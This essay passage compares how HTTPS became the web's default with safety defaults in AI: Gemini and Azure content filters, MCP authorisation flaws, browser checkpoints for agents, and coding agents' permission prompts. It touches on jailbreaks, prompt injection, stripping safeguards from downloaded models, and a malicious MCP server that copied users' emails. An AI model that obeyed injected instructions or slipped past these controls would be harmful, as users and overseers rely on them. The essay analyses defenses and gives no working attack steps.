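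Azure's and Gemini's thresholds aren't directly comparable. Azure's levels measure the severity of harm. Google's *Safety settings* explains that the Gemini API instead blocks content according to how likely it is to be unsafe, whatever the severity, so "The robot punched me" might get a higher score than "The robot slashed me up".

App developers who use Google's models cannot turn off some protections. Firebase's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms that built-in protections always cover. The adjustable filters mostly deal with material that is acceptable in some products but not in others.

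Google's default safety filters have become looser over time. Its older PaLM models blocked content at a medium or low probability of harm, depending on the category. In July 2024 the Gemini API still blocked at medium in all categories by default. The filters are now off by default. A developer who had never touched the settings could move an app from an early Gemini model to a recent one and lose the filters without deciding to. Cloudflare also changed the protection of millions of customers without asking them, but it made the protection stronger. Google's change is also hard to notice in its documentation. *Safety and content filters*, which covers Google Cloud's platform for businesses, lists "off" as the default, but one set of instructions on the same page still labels blocking at medium as the default.

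Google's reason is that its models are now safe enough without the extra filters, which may well be true. A well-trained model can decline harmful requests, and a second layer of blocking would reject more harmless ones. But the protection now depends on the model's training instead of a setting that anyone can look up, so a developer can assess it only by testing.

Microsoft kept tighter control. According to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, only "managed customers" could apply to switch the filters off, and new customers couldn't join that group at the time. A small company could loosen the filters but not remove them. In 2024, the filters for offensive text were on by default, but Azure's detection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, was optional and off by default.

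A web host could choose HTTPS for a customer without knowing anything about the site, but a cloud platform needs to know how a customer will use a model before choosing its content filter. A children's homework app and a crime novelist, for example, need different filters. Google gives the example of a video game whose developer wants more violent dialogue. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user called RandomGuy complained that the protections left after switching off the filters made Gemini "quite useless" for writing with stronger language. One forum post is weak evidence of demand for looser filters, but no comparable customers wanted unencrypted blogs.

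Cloudflare's method of testing an upgrade doesn't work for AI safety filters either. Its system could compare two copies of a page to check that nothing had broken, but when a filter blocks an answer, somebody has to judge whether the user should have received it.

### Security defaults in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is closer to HTTPS, because the disputes over it are about who may connect to what. An MCP server is a small program that gives an agent tools for tasks such as searching a database or sending email. Developers can build one with MCP's official software kits, and their servers inherit the kits' defaults.

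At first, MCP had no built-in way for a server to check whether an agent was authorised to use it. The March 2025 version added an optional one, as Bucknall and colleagues recount. It used OAuth, a common system that lets people give one program limited access to their account on another without sharing their password.

OAuth normally requires a program to register with a service in advance. But agents may connect to servers that the agents' developers have never heard of, so MCP relied on a method that lets a program register automatically when it connects. Each server's developer had to implement this registration safely, and many lacked the expertise. Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of real MCP servers that operated over the internet and used authorisation. In 96.6% of them, the researchers found a flaw in the registration method, such as one that let an attacker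 intercept the codes that grant access.

That figure covers any registration flaw, so it doesn't mean an attacker could take over nearly every server. But the developers of these servers had adopted the optional protection. It gave them a difficult security task, and almost all of them got some part of it wrong.

The November 2025 version of MCP moved to another method. An agent's program now gives the server a web address where its developer has published the program's details, and the server reads them there. MCP kept the old method as a fallback so that existing programs could still connect. But while the fallback works, developers of older servers have little reason to change, and attackers can still exploit the old flaws.

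A dispute in April 2026 concerned servers that run on the user's own computer, which the agent's program starts with a command stored in its configuration. The company OX Security reported that the official kits pass this command to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can alter the configuration can therefore make the computer run any command. One proposed fix would have allowed programs to start only verified servers, each described in a published file called a manifest.

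Anthropic replied that this wasn't a vulnerability in MCP, because the protocol relies on a trustworthy configuration and the application's developer is responsible for keeping it safe. An update to MCP's security policy made this position explicit.

Anthropic's position is reasonable for a configuration that only the computer's owner can edit, since someone who can already change files there can often do serious damage without MCP. It is weaker when the configuration comes from elsewhere, such as a project that a developer downloads or a web form where users add their own servers. Every application developer then has to recognise the danger and add a check. Cloudflare's customers ignored 70% of its recommendations, even though they only had to accept a change Cloudflare had prepared. A check in the official kits would protect far more people than advice to developers.

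The check would also have broken the way every existing local server starts, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Server developers would have had to publish manifests, and the developers of agent programs would have had to enforce them. Shopify could repair its customers' shops for HTTPS because it had access to all of them, but nobody has that kind of access to tens of thousands of independent MCP servers.

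Verification wouldn't catch everything either. An unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark worked as expected for 15 versions before its developer added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside server. MCP's official server catalogue has left source code scanning for a later stage.

A small group could still make the stricter choice. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation in December 2025, but two lead maintainers have final authority over its direction. They can change the official specification much more easily than anyone could have coordinated thousands of web hosts, though other developers don't have to follow it.

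### Models that anyone can download

People can use WordPress on WordPress.com or run the same free software on a server of their own. The 2016 switch covered only the sites on WordPress.com, because the company had no control over the others.

AI models have the same division. Some companies rent out access to a model, while others publish the model as a file. Anyone who downloads the file can delete the content filter that came with it, rewrite the model's standing instructions or train the model further until it stops refusing requests. The publisher can release a safer version later but can't make anyone install it.

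Rejecting a safety default has worse consequences for AI models than for websites. A site owner who rejected HTTPS mainly exposed the site's own visitors, and their browsers could warn them. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model usually wants the material those safeguards block. The victim may be a third person, such as the target of a scam, who has no software to detect what happened.

Downloadable models weaken defaults much more against deliberate misuse than against accidents, because most people who could be harmed by an agent's mistakes use whatever version they were given. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all relied on three families of models: GPT, Claude and Gemini. Their developers mostly keep their leading models on computers they or their cloud partners control, so their defaults still reach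 a large share of popular products. The index selected agents partly for their popularity and their developers' market value, so less prominent agents may depend more on downloadable models.

Downloadable models also have intermediaries. A company that hosts such a model, or packages it in an easy installer, can include a filter that is on by default. Most customers won't remove the filter, even though they could.

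### Customers gained and customers lost

An AI platform can gain from a safer default when the default prevents something its customers would never want. One example is checking that an MCP server is genuine. A business would gladly leave that check to its cloud provider, much as shopkeepers let Shopify handle certificates, and a rival that skipped it could advertise little more than a slightly easier setup. Filters for child sexual abuse material are an even easier case, because no legitimate customer would leave over them.

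Strict content filters are more likely to drive customers away from a platform. A novelist or a medical company whose legitimate requests keep failing can move to a platform with looser settings, or download a model and choose their own. Such competition could explain Google's move from "block some" to "off", but so could its stated reason, that its models behave better. Microsoft's stricter default may appeal to large companies that worry about an embarrassing answer, and Microsoft is less likely to lose other customers because any customer can adjust the threshold.

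Customers also have trouble rewarding a safer default in an AI product because they often can't see it. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index. By contrast, shoppers could see the padlock on a Shopify store, although on sites using Cloudflare the padlock could appear even when the connection between Cloudflare and the site's server was unencrypted.

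MCP's maintainers risk breaking programs that already work more than they risk losing paying customers. They could reduce that risk by applying a stricter default to new servers first. Cloudflare did something similar when it put every newly added domain on automatic upgrades while it was still working through its existing customers. New MCP servers would need a manifest from the start, and older ones would get a deadline so that the old way of starting a server didn't become another permanent fallback.

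## Browser makers' power over websites, and who could hold it in AI

A hosting company can switch only its own customers to HTTPS. Browser makers put pressure on the many sites that ran on their own servers or used a host that hadn't switched them. A site's owner can choose a host but not the browser that visitors use, so a penalty in a popular browser applies wherever the site is hosted.

### Search rankings and reserved features

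The earliest penalty came in August 2014, when Google began ranking HTTP sites lower in search results. Google's *HTTPS as a ranking signal* (2014) described the signal as "very lightweight". It affected fewer than 1% of searches and counted for less than page quality, though Google said it might strengthen the signal later. The hosts that advertised better rankings in 2016 were offering customers a very small advantage. Nobody seems to have measured the signal's effect, and Kerschbaumer and colleagues write only that it presumably helped.

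Browser makers then began to reserve features for secure pages. In February 2015 Weinberger, who worked on Chrome, announced a plan to limit five existing features to HTTPS, including full-screen display, location, and the camera and microphone. Two months later, Mozilla's *Deprecating Non-Secure HTTP* (2015) set out a broader plan. After a date still to be agreed, all new Firefox features would work only on secure sites, and HTTP sites would gradually lose some existing features.

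These limits protected users directly. If someone lets an HTTP page use the camera, an attacker who alters the page on the network can use the camera too. Mozilla also wanted to push sites to switch to HTTPS. Fortune (2015) quoted Richard Barnes, Firefox's security lead, and a colleague as wanting to make it "less appealing to deploy new things over HTTP". When readers complained, Barnes replied that HTTP sites would keep working but would become "less awesome".

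Chrome's developers removed features from HTTP pages once hardly any of those pages used them. According to *Intent to Remove* (2015), about 4% of camera and microphone use was insecure when they blocked it, and about 6% of location use was insecure when they proposed blocking that too. Secure location use occurred on 0.47% of page loads, so insecure use occurred on about 0.03%. Chrome blocked insecure location use in April 2016. Six months later, the location feature was still broken on NextBus, a site that gave bus arrival times in San Francisco. NextBus already had an HTTPS version but hadn't made it the default.

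Felt and colleagues attribute the growth of HTTPS among the biggest sites in 2016 to public demand for it and to features that browsers reserved for HTTPS pages, such as service workers, which let a page work without an internet connection. They counted the sites that switched but didn't ask the owners why, so this is the informed opinion of people who worked on browsers. Reserved features could also only influence sites that wanted them. The owner of a holiday photo blog, for example, lost nothing when browsers stopped letting HTTP pages use the camera.

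### "Not secure" labels

Browser labels also put pressure on the photo blog. In late 2014, Chrome's security team proposed that browsers mark HTTP pages as insecure. Chromium's *Marking HTTP As Non-Secure* argues that people rarely notice when a warning is missing, yet the only case in which browsers never showed one was plain HTTP, which offers no security.

The team suggested tying each step to the share of browsing that was already secure. Browsers would mark HTTP pages as dubious once that share passed 65% and as non-secure once it passed 75%. Above 85%, they would stop marking secure pages. Felt and colleagues describe the worry behind such thresholds, that people may stop noticing a warning they see all the time.

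In *Moving towards a more secure web*, Schechter (2016) announced the first label four months before it appeared. Chrome then extended the labels in stages.

| Date | HTTP pages that Chrome labelled "Not secure" |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Pages with password or card fields |
| October 2017 | Also any page where the user typed something, and every page in private browsing |
| July 2018 | All pages |
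| October 2018 | All pages, with the label turning red when the user typed |

The best evidence of an effect comes from the first stage. Google's *Next Steps Toward More Connection Security* (2017) reported that the share of desktop page visits that went to HTTP pages with password or card forms had fallen by 23% in about three months. Google gave no comparison group, and HTTP's share was already shrinking. Felt and colleagues found that HTTPS's share of desktop browsing rose by more than ten percentage points in 2016, or about 2.5 points a quarter. HTTP still had a quarter to a half of desktop browsing, depending on the measure, so its share was shrinking by roughly 5% to 10% a quarter. The share of visits to labelled pages fell at least twice as fast, which suggests that the label had an effect. Part of the 23% may come from site owners who moved a login form to a separate secure page and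 left the rest of the site on HTTP.

The evidence that the wider campaign worked is weaker. When the label reached all HTTP pages in July 2018, Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* reported that 83 of the top 100 sites used HTTPS by default, up from 37 when Google announced the labels, and that the share of Chrome traffic on Android that was secure had risen from 42% to 76%. This growth came before the July 2018 label, so that label could have caused it only if site owners switched in advance. Felt and colleagues tracked what appears to be the same list of 100 sites, and the two sets of figures together show how quickly those sites adopted HTTPS.

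| Date | Top sites with HTTPS by default | Average gain per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 24 | |
| September 2016, when Google announced the labels | 37 | 1.9 |
| February 2017 | 44 | 1.4 |
| July 2018 | 83 | 2.3 |

The top sites were switching to HTTPS at a rate of 1.9 a month before the announcement and an average of 2.1 a month afterwards, with no jump. But the last sites to switch are probably the most reluctant, so the pace might have slowed without the labels.

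The labels seem to have worked mainly by influencing site owners. Google said it intended the label partly to motivate them, and an owner can hardly ignore the words "Not secure" beside the name of the business. But DeBlasio and colleagues point out that users often miss such labels, and that Chrome shows a label only after the insecure connection has exposed the user. For that reason, Chrome now prompts users before making an insecure connection.

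### Insecure parts of secure pages

When a secure page includes insecure images, audio or video, all the major browsers now request them over HTTPS instead, according to Kerschbaumer and colleagues. The browsers block insecure scripts and embedded pages.

Blocking HTTP scripts on HTTPS pages at first discouraged site owners from switching, because they would lose adverts. As more sites switched, pressure grew on suppliers such as advertising companies to adopt HTTPS too, because without it they could no longer run their scripts on most of the web.

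### The P-256 deadline

On 3 December 2026, Google announced the newest penalty, a full-page warning for sites whose certificates depend on an authority's P-256 key. The warning is harsher than the "Not secure" label, and site owners have 102 days to prepare for it, until 15 March 2027. They had 22 months between Google's announcement of the "Not secure" labels and the label's appearance on all HTTP pages.

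Google says the pace reflects the increased urgency of moving to cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. It also urges owners to stop using P-256 keys on their own servers, but it has announced no penalty for those who don't.

The rule applies to the authorities' keys, so a fairly small number of authorities can make most of the changes. Automatic renewal also helps, because a site with a 90-day certificate has to replace it before the deadline anyway. If its authority changes keys promptly, the owner may never hear about the problem. An owner who renews by hand has to check the certificate and ask the authority or the hosting company for a new one. Chrome could not have set such a deadline in 2014, when most owners still installed certificates themselves.

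### Why browser makers could do this

There are few browsers, and even fewer browser engines, the software that loads and displays pages. Kerschbaumer and colleagues name three: Chromium (used by Chrome, Edge and Brave), Gecko (Firefox) and WebKit (Safari). The number of browsers matters because a browser that acts alone can lose users. If a page fails in one browser and works in another, the user will probably blame the browser. In 2015, a Mozilla donor warned that Mozilla's plan could backfire if other browsers didn't follow, and might send the donor back to a bigger competitor.

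The costs fell on other people. Site owners had to do the work, while Google only had to change what Chrome displayed. Google even stood to gain, because, as Cloudflare noted in 2018, people who feel safe on the web spend more time with the adverts and services that earn Google money. (Google moved far more slowly against tracking cookies, which support its own advertising.)

Software could also check compliance on every connection, because the tests had yes-or-no answers, such as whether a connection used HTTPS or whether a certificate depended on a P-256 authority key. Chrome needed no inspectors or appeals procedure, and it applied the same rules to a newspaper's site as to a bakery's.

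Browser makers also waited until most of the web had complied. When Google announced the July 2018 label, 69.7% of Chrome users' browsing was secure, according to Cloudflare, and Google expected the share to be high enough for the label by July. Let's Encrypt was offering free certificates by then. Barnes had faced a much angrier audience in 2015, when Let's Encrypt hadn't yet opened and readers quoted him certificate prices of $25 to $50 a year.

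### How AI differs

AI is similarly concentrated, because nearly all of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues rely on three families of models. But unlike browser makers, the companies behind those models would mostly be restricting their own products.

Google could label a bakery's website "Not secure" without losing any sales. If OpenAI makes its agent ask before every payment, its customers have to wait, and some may move to an agent that asks less often. A model developer's power over other companies that build products on its model is closer to a browser maker's power over websites. It could, for example, require their agents to ask before deleting files and cut off companies that don't comply. But it would lose the income from each company it cut off, and that company could switch to a rival's similar model.

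Checking is also harder. To find out whether a chatbot gives safe advice, a tester has to hold many conversations, judge the answers, and start again when the developer updates the model.

An agent's identity is much easier to check. ChatGPT Agent digitally signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can verify the signature with a key OpenAI has published. This works much like an HTTPS certificate, except that the visitor proves its identity to the site. Websites, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles traffic for millions of them, could refuse agents that don't sign their requests.

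At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents that signed its requests. Six others identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers. Refusing unsigned requests would therefore have blocked almost every agent and given developers a reason to disguise their agents better. Even if every agent signed its requests, the signatures would show only who built the agent, not whether an attacker had misled it.

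### The candidates

Several kinds of organisation could put pressure on AI developers from outside. They differ in what they could check and whom they could reach.

| Candidate | What it could check for itself | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| App stores | The access an app asks for | People who use an agent through a website or install it directly |
| Operating systems | The files, programs and networks an agent on the device uses | Users of agents that run on a company's computers |
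| Browsers | The requests an agent sends to websites | Users of agents that work outside the browser |
| Large buyers | Whatever the contract lets them inspect | Consumers and small businesses |
| Insurers | Customers' settings and past losses | Anyone without a policy |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Whether software follows its protocols | Developers who ignore the protocols |

Apple and Google control the main app stores for phones, but many AI agents are distributed outside those stores. Of the 30 agents in the index, 13 are business platforms, which companies mostly buy directly from the developer. Others, such as Claude Code, run from a command line. A store can also review an app without learning much about the model behind it, and the developer can replace that model at any time without changing the app.

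Operating system makers come closer to having the power that browser makers have over websites. Phones already require apps to get permission before using the camera, and a computer could keep every agent out of a user's documents until the user agrees. The burden would fall on the agents' developers, and the operating system could enforce the rule each time an agent opened a file. But it couldn't detect whether the user wanted a particular file deleted. Operating system makers also sell their own AI products. Microsoft, for example, would have been a poor judge of Recall in May 2024, when it planned to turn the feature on by default for its customers.

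### Browsers as a checkpoint for agents

Of the candidates, browsers have the most developed technical proposal. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for a browser to limit any agent that works through it. Suppose someone lets an agent shop on Amazon but wants it to spend no more than $50. The agent works by clicking on points on the screen. A rule about clicks couldn't enforce that limit, because the same point may open a product page at one moment and place an order at the next.

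A rule about which web addresses an agent may open can also fail. When Meng and colleagues stopped an agent from opening Hacker News directly, it could still reach the site through a search engine.

CELLMATE instead checks the requests that the browser sends to a site's server. However the agent reaches the order button, the order goes to the server as a request with a fixed meaning, and the browser can block that request if the total is over $50. In tests, rules of this kind blocked a set of prompt injection attacks and added 7.25% to 15% to the running time.

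However, the browser has to know which request places an order. Meng and colleagues expect each website to publish a list of its requests and what they mean, which they call an agent sitemap. They argue that site owners want to protect their users and already publish similar files, such as instructions for search engines. But their plan depends on the same millions of owners who took two decades to adopt HTTPS. Chrome could detect an HTTP page without its owner's help, but CELLMATE can't interpret a request until someone has described it.

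A model also has to choose the rules that suit each task. The best models chose correctly over 94% of the time, so a user who gives an agent many tasks should expect an occasional wrong choice. A browser could avoid this by applying a few fixed rules to every agent, such as asking the user before any payment, but it would still need to detect when an agent is about to pay.

Browser makers' incentives have changed too. Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas are browsers with built-in agents, and Google sells its own agents. According to Staufer and colleagues, a user couldn't easily step in once Comet had started a task. Perplexity could add a checkpoint for payments, but that would make its own product less convenient. Browser makers that don't sell an agent are in the best position to restrict agents.

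### Buyers and insurers

Large buyers can demand evidence before they sign a contract, and the index suggests that sellers respond. Of the 30 agents, 25 had documented compliance with at least one of the standards corporate customers commonly ask for, such as the security standard ISO 27001. Far fewer developers published tests of how safely their agents behaved. If buyers asked for those tests, or for agents that require approval by default, sellers would probably supply them. The US government made a similar demand when it required HTTPS on its own sites.

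HubSpot, a business software company, shows how little a buyer may get without asking. It had an outside firm try to break into its agent product, but published no methods or results. Its agents require approval for actions by default, although a customer can set them to run in the background without approval.

An insurer could charge more when a customer lets agents run without a sandbox, much as it might for a building without sprinklers. But it would need to know which settings lead to losses, and there are still few records of that. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents, which is far too few to base a price on. An insurer would also care only about losses it might have to pay for, and these may not include harm to a teenager who uses a free chatbot.

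### How little there is to judge

A gatekeeper that can't check an agent for itself has to rely on what the developer discloses. The index has entries for eight kinds of safety information on each agent, such as sandboxing, test results and known incidents. No public information was found for more than half of the 240 entries.

| Type of agent | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|
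| Chat applications | 44% |
| Browser agents | 60% |
| Business platforms | 66% |

Staufer and colleagues found no results from developers' own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself, as distinct from its model. This matters because a model that answers safely in a chat may still do damage once it has tools and a user's passwords. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had it in one.

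These figures measure what developers publish, and a developer may have good safeguards that it hasn't described. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies gave substantive comments. The index also stops at the end of 2025, so some gaps may have closed since then. Still, an app store or insurer that had used the index to compare two products would often have found no information on either.

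### The Agentic AI Foundation

The Agentic AI Foundation oversees the Model Context Protocol, which 20 of the 30 agents supported. It could add warnings about unverified servers to the protocol's official software development kits. But developers can ignore the specification, so the foundation has no equivalent of Chrome's full-page warning.

Bucknall and colleagues examined how the foundation makes decisions. Eight companies, the most the charter allows, hold its top tier of membership: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one member of the governing board, and the companies in the tier below share a single seat. Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto changes to the charter for the first three years because they contributed the original projects.

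A stricter rule would burden several of these companies, since it would restrict the agents they sell. Bucknall and colleagues warn that the protocol's leaders could refuse a security measure that conflicted with their employers' interests, though they don't accuse anyone of abusing this position. They also acknowledge the argument that concentrated control lets a small group impose security while the protocol is still growing.

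### Acting together

AI developers could try to avoid losing customers to one another by adopting a stricter default at the same time, but competition law makes this risky. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption to allow safety talks.

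The lawsuit concerns a slowdown, which would reduce what the companies offer their customers. An agreement that agents should ask before deleting files looks more like an ordinary technical standard, which companies routinely agree on. But a company's lawyers may still advise it to avoid any joint commitment while the case is open, particularly one that would make products slower or more expensive. The US Chamber of Commerce reported in November 2026 that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

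Browser makers mostly didn't need a private agreement because they shared their plans publicly. Chrome's team posted its 2014 proposal on public mailing lists, including one of Mozilla's, and invited each browser maker to choose its own timetable. Mozilla planned to take its proposals to a standards group. Each company could then act alone, knowing roughly what the others intended. AI developers could publish proposed defaults too, but the first to adopt them would risk losing customers, whereas Google risked very little by labeling HTTP sites as insecure.

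### The objection to gatekeepers

Mozilla's 2015 announcement drew 288 comments, and many of the complaints were about power. One reader, recalling students who had run web servers from their dorm rooms, feared that certificates would end this. Another predicted that governments would silence a site by having its certificate cancelled. Eric Mill, who supported the change, took the first worry seriously. His *We're Deprecating HTTP And It's Going To Be Okay* discusses an essay by Ben Klemens, who called Mozilla's requirement the real end of the do-it-yourself era.

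Let's Encrypt answered most of the complaint about cost, since a student can now get a free certificate in minutes. The complaint about control is harder to dismiss, because the P-256 deadline shows that one company can give sites around the world three months to change something most of their owners have never heard of. Google probably has a good reason for the deadline, but the owners had no say in it.

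A single timetable can also suit one country better than another. In February 2017, people using Chrome on Windows spent 76% of their browsing time on HTTPS pages in the United States, 52% in Japan and 44% in South Korea. If Chrome had labelled every HTTP page that month, these users would have seen the label for about a quarter of their browsing time in the United States and more than half in South Korea. Felt and colleagues recommended checking for such differences before changing what browsers display.

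The power would be more dangerous in AI if it covered content. Chrome's HTTPS rules never depended on a page's content, so a government critic and a government ministry could both comply. A gatekeeper that decided which answers a chatbot may give would be judging speech. If the gatekeeper also sold a chatbot, it could call a rival's product unsafe to keep it out. Rules about signatures, sandboxes and approval for payments leave much less room for either.

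Who writes those rules matters too. Bucknall and colleagues contrast the Agentic AI Foundation with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the standards behind HTTPS. A randomly chosen committee of active contributors appoints many of the IETF's leaders, and a similar committee can remove one by a three-quarters vote. Companies still have a great deal of influence because they pay many of the people who do the work. But the community around the Model Context Protocol lacks the IETF contributors' means of removing a leader who blocks a security measure for an employer's sake.

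## Turning the default on without overwhelming users

After years of pressure on website owners, a few per cent of page visits still used HTTP. Google's remaining option was to ask Chrome's users whether to load HTTP pages, but users might stop reading the warnings if they saw too many.

### Chrome's default since October 2026

Chrome now deals with each visit as follows:

1. It tries to reach the site over HTTPS, even if the link says HTTP.
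2. If that fails and the site is public, Chrome warns the user that an attacker could read or change whatever passes between them and the site. The user can go back or continue.
3. If the user continues, Chrome remembers the approval. It asks again only if the user goes at least two weeks without visiting the site.
4. If the address is local, such as 192.168.0.1 for a home router or "intranet/" for a company's internal pages, Chrome connects over HTTP without asking.

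Remembering the user's approval, in the third step, prevents many repeat warnings. Thompson and colleagues put insecure visits at roughly one in 50, and most users run into them regularly, so a warning every time would have been a nuisance. Someone who checks a bowling club's HTTP site every Sunday now sees only one warning. But the approval applies to the site on any network. As Google describes the feature, the same person would get no warning when checking the club's results from an airport, where an attack is more likely.

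Google exempted local addresses from the warnings because their owners can't easily get certificates, and because an attacker would have to be on the same local network. Users who want warnings there too can choose a stricter setting. Google also removed one reason for public sites to stay on HTTP. Some makers of routers and similar devices host a set-up page on the web that has to contact the device in the user's home. Browsers blocked that contact if the page used HTTPS, because the device used HTTP. Chrome now allows it once the user agrees.

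Google introduced the warnings in stages.

| Date | Who got the warnings |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Anyone who turned them on |
| 2025 | A small percentage of users, as a trial |
| 2026 (planned for April) | Over a billion people who had opted in to Enhanced Safe Browsing, a stronger set of protections in Chrome |
| October 2026 | Everyone, unless they turn the setting off |

The Enhanced Safe Browsing group was much larger than the trial group, but its members were still likely to tolerate the change because they had already chosen extra protection. Google also announced the final date a year ahead and contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits.

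In the trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that after the launch, nearly 95% of desktop users saw none in a given week, and fewer than 1% saw three or more. Phone users saw even fewer warnings. These early figures should improve as Chrome records which HTTP sites each person visits regularly.

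These figures count warnings and don't show what people did about them. Even if very few people see Google's warning, all of them might click through it.

### Firefox falls back without asking

Mozilla chose a milder default. Since version 136, released in March 2025, Firefox has tried HTTPS first for every page. If the site doesn't support HTTPS or takes too long to respond, Firefox loads the page over HTTP without notifying the user. Earlier versions tried HTTPS automatically only in private windows and for typed addresses.

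In the first three weeks, the feature accounted for 57% of the page loads that Firefox could upgrade, more than all other methods combined. Mozilla estimates that HTTPS requests from Firefox rose by at least 1.5%, although traffic also varies by season. Mozilla had concluded that too few people turned on its strict mode for it to protect users in general.

Even with the silent fallback, the feature helps against someone who only listens, such as an internet provider recording which pages its customers read.

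Firefox could probably copy Chrome now without overwhelming its users. Before the change, 7.9% of Firefox page loads stayed on HTTP, but 5.5% of all loads went to local addresses, leaving 2.4% on the public web. That is close to Chrome's share, so if Firefox exempted local addresses and remembered sites as Chrome does, its users would presumably see about as few warnings. Google says Chrome is the first browser to turn this protection on for everyone and hopes others will follow.

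### An attacker who blocks HTTPS

When an HTTPS connection fails, neither Firefox nor Chrome can tell whether the site lacks HTTPS or an attacker on the network is blocking it. Firefox then loads the insecure page. Chrome prompts the user to decide, but the user usually has even less information than the browser about why the connection failed.

A site can already prevent this with HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security), an instruction that makes browsers use only HTTPS for that site. But the browser has to receive the instruction before it can follow it, so the first visit is unprotected unless the site is on a list that comes with the browser. In *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced*, van Diepen, Zapletal and Kuipers (2026) found that this list has only about 165,000 correctly configured domains and omits most major international banks.

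The HSTS-Enforced proposal would reverse the arrangement by having the browser use HTTPS for every site unless the site had declared that it needs HTTP. The site's owner could declare this through a new entry in the domain's DNS records, signed with DNSSEC so that an attacker couldn't forge it, or through a list of HTTP-only sites built into the browser. The list's operator would check each site from several places on the internet before adding it, and would release a new version about every six weeks. If HTTPS failed and the browser found no declaration, it would refuse to connect rather than ask the user what to do. An attacker who blocked HTTPS could therefore only prevent the connection.

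The proposal would work well for owners who knowingly use HTTP for a reason, but badly for those who have forgotten their site exists. Many of the remaining HTTP sites could have had free certificates for a decade, and their owners are no more likely to file a declaration than to install a certificate. Some home routers would also cause trouble, because their set-up pages use names that look like public addresses. Zapletal therefore suggests introducing the declarations first and removing the fallback to HTTP only once they work reliably. Until then, Chrome's protection against this attack depends on people taking a rare warning seriously.

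### How rare a warning has to be

Chrome's history suggests that a safe setting should become the default once exceptions are rare enough for people to notice a warning. In 2015, when most page visits in Chrome still used HTTP, today's default would have interrupted people all day. DeBlasio and colleagues say that the "Not secure" label was the strongest warning a browser could give at the time without spoiling the web for users.

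The rule is based on the idea that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. The clearest recent evidence comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The agent regularly asked them to approve commands. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the test was about.

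Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers who reached 50 requests may already have been fast clickers, so repetition may not explain the whole drop. The testers also had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic used the result to justify a change to its product. Even so, a drop of that size fits research on other security warnings.

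The 17% is more troubling than the 5% because it comes from testers who had seen few requests, and five in six of them still missed the danger. Those who missed it either didn't read the command or didn't understand it. Showing fewer warnings would have helped, but a warning protects people poorly if they can't understand it, even when warnings are rare.

Browser makers had a similar problem with certificate warnings in the 2000s, when most people ignored them and some argued for dropping them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) recall in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that researchers instead simplified the wording, cut the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic where they could, and that people then heeded the warnings more often.

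### Where agents start

Wang and colleagues compared 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and sorted many of them by what they allow before the user configures anything. An open default allows everything, a partial one allows common actions and asks about riskier ones, and a closed one blocks or asks about anything beyond narrow limits.

| Agent | Default in April 2026 | What it allowed at the start |
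|---|---|---|
| Aider | Open | Everything, with no sandbox |
| Cursor | Partial | Editing files, but it asked before running commands |
| Claude Code | Partial | Reading files, but it asked before most edits and commands |
| Codex | Closed | Working inside the project folder, without network access |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Closed | Very little without asking |
| Copilot CLI (GitHub) | Closed | Nothing in a folder until the user had trusted it |
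| OpenClaw | Tiered | Tools inside the sandbox, but little outside it |

The "open" and "closed" labels are rough. Codex counts as closed although it can rewrite every file in a project without asking. Wang and colleagues also list two modes of Cursor and Copilot CLI as open defaults, but users have to turn those modes on, so Aider is the only agent in the table that is open by default.

Claude Code's entry is already out of date. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews risky actions and the user mostly isn't asked for permission. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes this as the built-in starting mode for current versions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. Codex changed less. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a commentator's review from late August, still lists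 Codex's default as access to the project folder with the network blocked.

### What people do with an agent's requests

Before August, Claude Code defaulted to the obvious safe choice of asking the user. Users approved 93% of its requests, according to figures Anthropic published in the spring, and 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a careful person would approve most of them too, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Some of those rejections must have been about taste rather than safety, but they show that people read what an agent gives them when they care about the question.

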